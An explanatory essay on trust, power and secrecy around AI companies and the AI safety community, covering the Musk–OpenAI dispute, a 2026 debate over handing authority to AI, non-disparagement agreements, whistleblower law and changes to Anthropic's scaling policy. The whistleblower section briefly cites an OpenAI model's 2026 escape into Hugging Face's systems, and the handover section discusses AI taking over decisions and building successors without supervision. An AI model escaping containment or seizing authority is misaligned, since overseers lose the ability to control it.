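
OpenAI's founders worried from the beginning about who would control AI. In May 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which a LessWrong user compiled from court documents and the company's own releases.

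According to OpenAI's account of the correspondence, the founders had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. They began to discuss a for-profit company and who would control it. On 20 September, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts".

Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk had said that he didn't want to control the final AI, but they thought the negotiations had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him. In *OpenAI Email Archives*, they added that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create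 one, and for the same reason they thought it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. This objection would hold even if Musk's intentions were good, because his intentions could change.

The two men questioned Altman's character more directly. In their email, they told him that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgements during the negotiations, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes both passages.

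Musk replied the same day that he had had enough. In the version in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he tells the others to do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and says he will stop funding OpenAI until they firmly commit to stay. He left in 2018 and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023. Altman became chief executive despite the doubts. The founders had wanted to prevent Google from controlling the technology alone, but in less than two years they feared what one of them might do with it.

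In early 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, alleging that they "stole a charity" when they moved to a structure with a for-profit arm. OpenAI's lawyers said that a nonprofit board still runs OpenAI, that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit company and tried to gain control of it, and that he sued only after founding a competitor (Gold and Delouya, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, 2026). On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had waited too long to sue. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed those claims (SFist, *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case*, 2026).

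Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports Musk's complaint that the court had never ruled on the merits. He was right on that point. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal analysis, explains that the verdict form told jurors to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had breached its charitable trust. When Mondaq's analysis appeared, Musk wanted to appeal but had not formally done so, because the court had yet to issue the separate judgment he had asked for. His antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were continuing, while a mediator tried to settle the whole dispute.

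The emails are better evidence of distrust than anything the founders said at the trial, because they date from years before the lawsuit. But they became public through a legal fight, and OpenAI released some of them itself to support its case that Musk had wanted control.

### Ngo's claims about structural power-seeking

A group can alarm people even if nobody in it wants to be a dictator. In January 2026, Dario Amodei ranked AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, though he admitted that this was awkward for the head of an AI company to say. In the warning, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he mentioned the companies' control of large data centres.

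Richard Ngo had already raised a similar worry about the AI safety community in 2024, while working at OpenAI. *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* makes three claims, the first of which is that the community is "structurally power-seeking". Ngo means that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power, whatever its members' motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, favoring people who worry about AI risk when hiring and making grants, keeping research secret and recruiting students.

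Every group that wants to achieve something does some of this. Ngo thinks the AI safety community does more of it than most advocacy groups because it judges actions by their results, feels unusual urgency and responsibility, and focuses on elites with similar motives. An outsider can reasonably conclude that MIRI and a frontier company both want a say over what everyone else may build, even if the two feel they have little in common.

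Ngo's second claim is that people resist groups that gain power, whatever reasons those groups give. Members of the public had already criticized the community for keeping models closed and relying on billionaires, and journalists had portrayed it as a conspiracy. Critics asked whose values an "aligned" AI would have, and a movement formed to speed up AI development and publish its code. Ngo considers this suspicion a useful habit, because people who want power often invent good reasons for it afterwards.

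An observer can also become more afraid of a group without thinking any worse of its leaders. If sincere and self-interested leaders are equally keen to raise money, the observer learns nothing about their motives when the group raises a billion dollars. But the group can now do far more harm if its leaders are self-interested.

The third claim is that power-seeking strategies will become riskier. People who took AI seriously early can turn a modest amount of money or time into enormous influence if AI becomes as important as they expect. But as others notice that control over AI is worth having, people who are extremely good at power struggles will compete for it, and a strategy that worked when few people cared could fail badly.

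Ngo proposes putting more weight on legitimacy, through work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much power, since outsiders are less likely to see this as a bid for control. Ngo also proposes valuing decision-makers' general competence more than whether they already worry about AI. As the danger becomes more obvious, Ngo expects capable people to recognise it by themselves and to be better at handling a confusing crisis.

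The third, which Ngo thinks may matter most in practice, is to stop believing it is your job to "ensure" a good outcome. Someone who must ensure success has to control everybody who might spoil the plan. Those people resist, which makes the planner more worried and more controlling, and that provokes more resistance. Ngo would rather people make contributions that improve the odds if the rest of the world cooperates. A pivotal act is nearly the opposite, because it is meant to work even if nobody else cooperates.

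A later commenter gave Ngo's post a score of zero. The commenter accepted its factual statements but thought Ngo and many readers had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue. The commenter argued that American voters are split into hostile camps, so any prominent subject will probably divide them unless the country changes how it votes. Advocates need public attention to get laws passed, and the commenter expected this attention to polarise people however cooperatively the advocates behave.

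Two attacks on the community show how hard it is to tell sincere concern from self-interest. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win regulation that would favour the company. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, weren't faking their concern. In September 2026, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, argued that effective altruists were trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans. According to the Free Press Journal, he cited Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as a warning that the movement's language can hide self-interest.

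Both men asked who would gain from the warnings, as Ngo's second claim predicts. But Sacks belonged to an administration that wanted fast AI development, and Palantir sells AI software to governments, so both might have attacked any campaign for tighter rules. Nobody can say whether gentler tactics would have prevented their attacks. The commenter's objection is also weaker for relations inside the community, where the two-party system matters less. If a laboratory gives up the idea of ensuring the outcome, its allies have less to fear from it, whatever happens in Congress.

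### The November 2026 dispute over ceding decisions to AI

Even if no person or group seizes power, people might gradually hand it to machines. Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture at Harvard, describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the money better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, competition gives its owners a strong incentive to remove them. When this happens across the economy, humans lose their leading role without anyone having decided that they should. Ball thinks many people in the industry quietly expect this, and doesn't regard it as a good future.

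Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that if an AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare handing over authority to giving up driving once autonomous cars are safer.

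Mills also cited remarks by Amodei, who told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and order humans around. An old presentation slide had described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Amodei had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

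Rival executives were already speaking against handing society over to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept such a "handover". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Ball told Mills that expecting a handover was extraordinarily common in AI safety circles, though people there didn't always think it was good.

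Amodei replied the day the report appeared. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will to AI, and called turning over governance to AI a terrible idea. Defenders of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but thinks people should reject autocracy even if it's true, and he applies the same argument to rule by AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, explains that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei supports much of the second, but wants limits where it would destroy jobs too quickly or let AI build its own successors without proper supervision. Axios stood by its report.

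The report's evidence is uneven. It relies on unnamed people for its account of opinion inside Anthropic and doesn't say how many employees hold the view. Amodei's remarks are public, and they mostly concern particular tasks, so they fit his distinction fairly well. But AFP's article in The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, notes that his reply didn't address those earlier remarks. His reply also didn't say where he would draw the line on AI building AI, although Anthropic had told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

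Everyone in the dispute also had a commercial interest. Anthropic had listed its shares a week earlier, and Wang, Altman and Ball work for its competitors. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praised human control while building much the same products. Castro, too, thought the executives' positions might be closer than their language suggested.

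In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz defends Amodei's consistency and calls the Axios framing uncharitable at best. He traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. But he argues that none of the companies has a workable plan for keeping people in charge. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed a handover. Boaz Barak of OpenAI hopes that AI monitors can help humans keep control if progress isn't too fast. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak thinks humans will lose control on the present path and doesn't know a good way to limit the pace.

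*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, rejects the distinction Amodei relies on. It argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such machines at all, and that nobody has voted for them. In September CBS had asked Amodei whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He said he feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could, and suggested some form of joint oversight by elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange.

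Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad as one. But enforcing that plan would also require giving someone the power to inspect data centres worldwide and force unwilling countries to comply. People who already distrust Anthropic or the US government would want to know who gave the inspectors their orders.

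## Secrecy and limits on what members may say

Someone who fears what an AI project would do with power will want to know what it is working on, but the people running it may have a good reason not to tell. Publishing a discovery that could speed up dangerous AI makes it available to everyone, including the least careful developer. But secrecy also prevents colleagues from checking the work, and a group that has achieved nothing can give the same reason for its silence.

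### The case for withholding results

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a page on the EA Forum, lists several of Bostrom's categories. A data hazard is a specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard can arise when the information is already public, because pointing to it shows people which part matters. An AI researcher might therefore do harm just by mentioning that an obscure old method looks promising.

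Research meant to make AI safe can also make it more capable. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a similar discovery about AI would be safe to publish. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can identify a photograph of a cat, though it can't do this by itself. Soares couldn't tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find, so he favoured potentially very long delays before releasing anything. Delay keeps the choice open, since a group can't take back a result once it has published it.

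This argument is weaker if human-level AI is close, as Soares acknowledged, because new theory would then have little time to affect how companies build it. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and Soares didn't want a policy that was safe only if human-level AI was close.

### MIRI's 2018 policy and its results

In 2018 MIRI made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results internal unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected the release to bring a specific safety benefit.

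MIRI had other reasons for secrecy besides the risk of speeding up AI. It was in a hurry, and its leaders thought explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would take time away from having better ones. Soares wrote that most people in the field looked at MIRI "kind of funny" for being excited about its theories, so he doubted they would miss much because of the secrecy.

Fear of discovering something dangerous had also begun to inhibit the researchers, many of whom avoided ideas whose consequences they hadn't thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside. The new policy was meant to give them that freedom all the time. The evidence for this benefit was the researchers' own impressions, and retreats may help people think for other reasons, such as the quiet.

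MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Attracting and assessing new researchers would be harder, scholars elsewhere would offer less criticism, and donors would struggle to tell whether the work deserved their money. Soares still expected research to go faster overall.

In late 2019 MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The researchers had been looking for a new foundation for AI that people could understand and align, to replace the training methods companies use. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in this research to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether the staff had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Outside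 specialists might have helped him find out, but they hadn't seen the research. Most of MIRI's other work was also private, and MIRI warned that its public papers were unrepresentative of its work.

Open research on hard problems often fails too, so the failure doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake. But between 2018 and 2020 an outsider could hardly tell whether MIRI was close to a breakthrough or stuck, since it would have published about as little either way. MIRI announced the failure itself, which counts in favour of its honesty, but outsiders had to take its word for what had gone wrong. Secrecy can also be hard on insiders, as the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor has described.

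Donors continued to support MIRI, which in 2020 received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on AI risk. These funders may have heard more in private than the public did, or they may have relied on their opinion of the researchers. An unknown group that asked for money without showing its results would probably have had more trouble raising it.

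### OpenAI's exit agreements

The information-hazard argument for keeping research secret gives a company no reason to stop former employees from saying that its managers are reckless or break their promises. Companies prevent such statements with non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism even if it contains no secrets. These often accompany non-disclosure agreements, which protect confidential information.

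In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to accept an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Anyone who admitted that the agreement existed would be breaking it. Piper had seen the agreement, and Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her description.

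Those who refused to sign stood to lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. A termination letter that Vox published, and that the blogger Hasnain quotes, required people with vested equity to sign a release within 60 days to keep it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign.

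Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He called himself "genuinely embarrassed" by the provision and wrote that he hadn't known about it, though he should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it had been in place since 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Vox then obtained company documents with both men's signatures. Gizmodo took the signatures as a sign that Altman did know. They weaken his account but don't disprove it, because a chief executive may sign papers without reading every clause.

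The accusation later reached a court in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In April 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, had made a declaration for a brief filed by former employees. Markov alleged in it that Altman had "directly lied" to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices.

OpenAI retreated within days of the first Vox report. On 23 May it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. A spokesperson quoted in NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements* said the company was "incredibly sorry" and would remove such terms from its standard exit papers. The release excluded mutual agreements, in which the company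 had also promised not to criticise the employee, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as covering a majority of past employees, not all of them.

Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat could have kept people quiet. Former employees' silence would be some evidence that the company behaves well if they were free to complain, but it is no evidence either way if they have all promised never to criticise it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that appeared soon after the memo, proposed that former employees who were free to criticise OpenAI say so in the comments, so that readers could draw their own conclusions about those who didn't. It noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release.

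Secrecy can also protect weak accusations. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* presents their public charges as thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Readers who already distrusted OpenAI could assume that the signatories knew far worse things they couldn't repeat, while its defenders could assume that they had little more to tell.

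### Anthropic's agreements

That summer, Habryka of Lightcone wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements that employees weren't allowed to mention. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Neel Nanda confirmed signing one after six months at the company in 2022. Nanda received a cash payment for signing and had no equity to lose. The offer was not threatening, but Nanda later regretted undervaluing the freedom to speak. Anthropic lifted both the non-disparagement clause and the duty to keep it secret when Nanda asked.

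Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to mention it, and regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". Habryka objected that the agreements he had seen clearly forbade any mention of the clause, and asked whether McCandlish's statement was a lie.

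In a follow-up, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic wasn't denying that it had offered confidential agreements. He said it was now releasing everyone from the duty to hide them, but would still honour its other obligations, such as those in mutual agreements. This supports Habryka's account of the wording of the old contracts, though it doesn't show that McCandlish meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic's practice was also milder than OpenAI's, because people who refused to sign lost nothing they had already earned. Until the summer of 2024, however, outsiders couldn't tell which former employees of either company had promised to keep quiet. An employee who is free to disclose an agreement may also still be barred from saying what is wrong with the company.

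### Law and company rules by late 2026

Most American whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct, so they may not protect an employee who thinks a model is dangerous if the company has broken no law. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, was written for the largest AI developers and does cover some warnings about danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the law covers too few people. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but leaves out contractors, outside auditors and staff in other roles.

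A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by protecting current and former employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model's escape into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. If an employee had foreseen the escape and warned the government, it's unclear whether current law would have protected them. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

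Anthropic published a policy that lets staff anonymously report suspected violations of its responsible scaling policy, the safeguards it has promised. But AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, pointed out that the reporting policy did not cover other kinds of misconduct, which Anthropic handled under rules it had not made public.

OpenAI's rules on confidential information caused a new dispute in October 2026, when three safety researchers it had fired spoke publicly about their dismissals. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Both wrote that the company had objected to their contacts with outside safety groups, and Korbak named METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to examine the incident. Korbak added that OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. Jasmine Wang wrote that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's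 email, which she'd had for earlier work and couldn't get the IT staff to remove.

In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI responded that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. It denied punishing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter. A company that stores dangerous technology does need to control access to sensitive information. Without details of the alleged violations, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used it as a pretext.

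### Whether secrecy or distrust comes first

Secrecy can make people suspicious, but in some of these cases the suspicion came first. According to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, Kokotajlo said he lost trust in OpenAI and then quit, so the exit agreement can't have been the original cause of his distrust. OpenAI's founders were questioning one another's motives in 2017, about two years before the equity provision appeared, so the provision can't explain their doubts. The quarrel and the provision may be unrelated, since companies without such quarrels also use restrictive contracts.

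The 2026 firings suggest that distrust and limits on speech can feed each other. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to safety organisations. OpenAI also said it had lost trust in the researchers, but blamed their handling of sensitive information. In a letter quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the three researchers worried that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. If they were right, OpenAI's response to distrust would create more of it.

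MIRI did not give distrust as a reason for its policy. But Soares wanted to choose later which groups would see a finding, and considered favouring those with a strong commitment to the common good and a cautious attitude to security. That implies some doubt about other people's judgement, though not necessarily their honesty. The belief that one mistake might kill everyone could also explain both the secrecy and the doubt.

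It's hard to find signs that MIRI's silence ruined its reputation. Its new chief executive, Malo, announced the turn towards policy and public communication in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. One commenter claimed that almost as many people distrusted MIRI's public honesty as trusted it, but the only evidence was the votes on the commenter's own rude remark. That remark was about a gloomy post Yudkowsky published in 2022, not about unpublished research. Somebody else replied that even people who disagreed with MIRI or disliked it usually found it candid.

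One possible reason is that MIRI announced its policy in advance and listed its drawbacks, while OpenAI and Anthropic used agreements that were themselves secret and had to explain them once others found out. People may more easily forgive a group that says it will keep secrets than one that hides that it has any. But three organisations are too few to establish this, and people would have been warier of the two companies anyway because they had far more money and power than MIRI.

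## AI companies founded on safety grounds, and the money and friendships around them

People who feared advanced AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, and others who shared that fear gave the companies money, recruits and a good reputation. Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds much AI safety work, were early investors in Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours steered engineers towards jobs there. Critics in the same community now say that the two companies sped up the technology they were supposed to make safe. Unlike other opponents of the industry, these critics have the added grievance that they or their friends helped the companies.

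Staying at the frontier is expensive. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original mission, but an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

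Amodei (2026) defends building AI at all by arguing that the size of the danger depends on how people build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He also believes that a careful company can lead its rivals to be more careful too, in a "race to the top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

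In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. His larger objection is that Anthropic's idea of "the top" is still far from safe enough to justify joining the race to superintelligence, and that the company could set the same example from second place.

Critics often go further and say the companies broke their word. Whether that's fair depends on whether a company made a clear promise or let people believe in one it hadn't made. Breaking a clear promise gives people good reason to doubt the company's next one. If people misunderstood, it may be nobody's fault, but a company that notices a misunderstanding in its favor and doesn't correct it has also misled people.

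### Staying behind the frontier

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised that it "sets new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks". This surprised people who thought the company had promised not to lead. In a post that later disappeared, Moskovitz wrote that Amodei had given him the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had talked to Amodei in October 2022 and come away with much the same idea, that Anthropic would build the strongest models for its own research but sell only second-best ones and let somebody else move first.

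Nobody found a public promise to this effect. An Anthropic researcher who joined in 2023 remembered a vaguer strategy of thinking carefully about releases and advancing AI where that helped safety research. A critic replied that another employee, left unnamed, had called the stronger version widespread in 2022. After learning what that employee had said, the researcher thought the critic had described it inaccurately.

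Other defenders pointed out that Claude 3 did little better than GPT-4 on most tests, so Anthropic might not have advanced the frontier anyway. One doubted that a start-up could raise billions while pledging never to sell the best product. Somebody replied that OpenAI had raised more than that while telling investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Two very different people got the impression from Amodei that Anthropic would hold back, so he probably did say something like that in private. But he may have been describing a plan that later changed, not making a promise. The public evidence fits a misunderstanding better than a broken commitment. Still, Anthropic gained goodwill among effective altruists from this belief, so it had a reason to correct the belief before the launch.

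### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and let California's attorney general sue them. Anthropic told legislators in July that it would support the bill if they amended it. The company wanted the state to penalise developers mainly after a disaster rather than police their precautions beforehand, and it opposed a new state agency for AI. Legislators made several of the changes. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it in September.

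Michael Dickens, an effective altruist who writes about where to give money, accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken the bill and succeeding. The company did ask for weaker enforcement, and it got much of what it wanted. Anthropic argued that the science of AI safety was too young for detailed rules, which might force companies to take the wrong precautions.

Anthropic hadn't promised to back every safety bill, but it disappointed people who expected a company founded on safety to want strong rules even when they were expensive. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, the California law that protects some whistleblowers but mostly requires companies to be open about their safety work. A sceptic could therefore say Anthropic prefers rules that cost it little.

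### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy was a much clearer promise. The first version, from September 2023, tied each level of dangerous ability to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted by PC Gamer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

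The company loosened some details over time. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), it finished one round of tests three days late in 2024 and then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the same month it began using Level 3 safeguards, it changed a footnote so that its Level 3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

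Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause even if rivals did not. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company must also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

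- Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and by the time such studies finish there are stronger models.
- Governments had done less than it hoped.
- It might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. The research organisation RAND had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

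Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, worked on the rewrite and gave his reasons for it on LessWrong. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the required security ready by then without stopping development, perhaps for years, and he thought that if Anthropic paused alone, some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. He also worried that the old rule distorted the company's judgement by pressuring staff to argue that each new model fell below the threshold.

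Habryka replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, like Odysseus tied to the mast so that he couldn't give in to temptation, and had told him to hold the company to it. He exempted Karnofsky, whose statements had seemed consistent, but argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can rewrite the rule at will. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic and had defended the old policy, answered that its text had made clear when the company would pause. He had never denied that the text might change.

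Karnofsky conceded that people could easily have thought there was a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made plans because of it. He also pointed out that when METR introduced the idea in 2023, it suggested an escape clause for companies whose rivals raced ahead, and wanted any company that used the clause to tell its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Habryka thought Anthropic's own policy had read as unconditional.

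GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also describes the first version as a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. This is the strongest charge against Anthropic, because the promise was in writing and the company withdrew it when it was about to become a burden. But Anthropic withdrew it openly and, by its own account, before reaching the levels at which it would have had to stop.

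The damage may extend beyond Anthropic. Habryka estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into plans built on testing models and getting companies to make conditional promises. Another researcher thought this was an overstatement. The law also depends on companies' safety frameworks, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and follow it. One commenter noted that this requirement means less if a framework commits the company to little.

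Later versions restored some outside checks. Since April 2026 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to ask for an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has a section on external review. The company has also met some of its nonbinding goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early, though Anthropic both chose this goal and judged whether it had met it.

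On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. No rule forced it to do so, and Amodei said no particular danger had prompted the delay, which gives staff six more weeks for safety and security work. This supports Karnofsky's claim that a company without a binding promise may still hold back. However, this was a mild test. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on the news, and the old policy might have required a stop of several years.

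### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes what the team would get in two different ways. The summary at the top says OpenAI is starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort" (compute is the computing power needed to train and run AI). Further down, OpenAI says it will dedicate the 20% over four years to the problem of aligning superintelligence, and that it expects many teams to contribute.

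OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to 20%, and that executives routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI didn't answer his request for comment.

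That summer OpenAI told US senators that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and promised to keep honouring it (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The company had moved the team's researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought this might have advantages over keeping them separate, but agreed that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

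The wording allowed for a much smaller contribution than most people imagined. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, a fifth would be 20 units, or five a year if spread evenly over four years. If the company was using 1,000 units a year by 2026, those five would be 0.5% of the total, while somebody who remembered only "20% for safety" would have expected 200. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether it would get the same amount each year. OpenAI could have given it 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth.

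Read literally, OpenAI's promise of computing power runs until July 2027 and isn't reserved for one team, so nobody can yet prove that the company broke it. But the summary that most readers saw linked the computing power to the new team, and OpenAI refused that team's requests until the team's leaders left. OpenAI largely caused the misunderstanding. It could resolve the remaining doubt by publishing how much computing power it has used on aligning superintelligence since 2023.

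### Shares, households and careers

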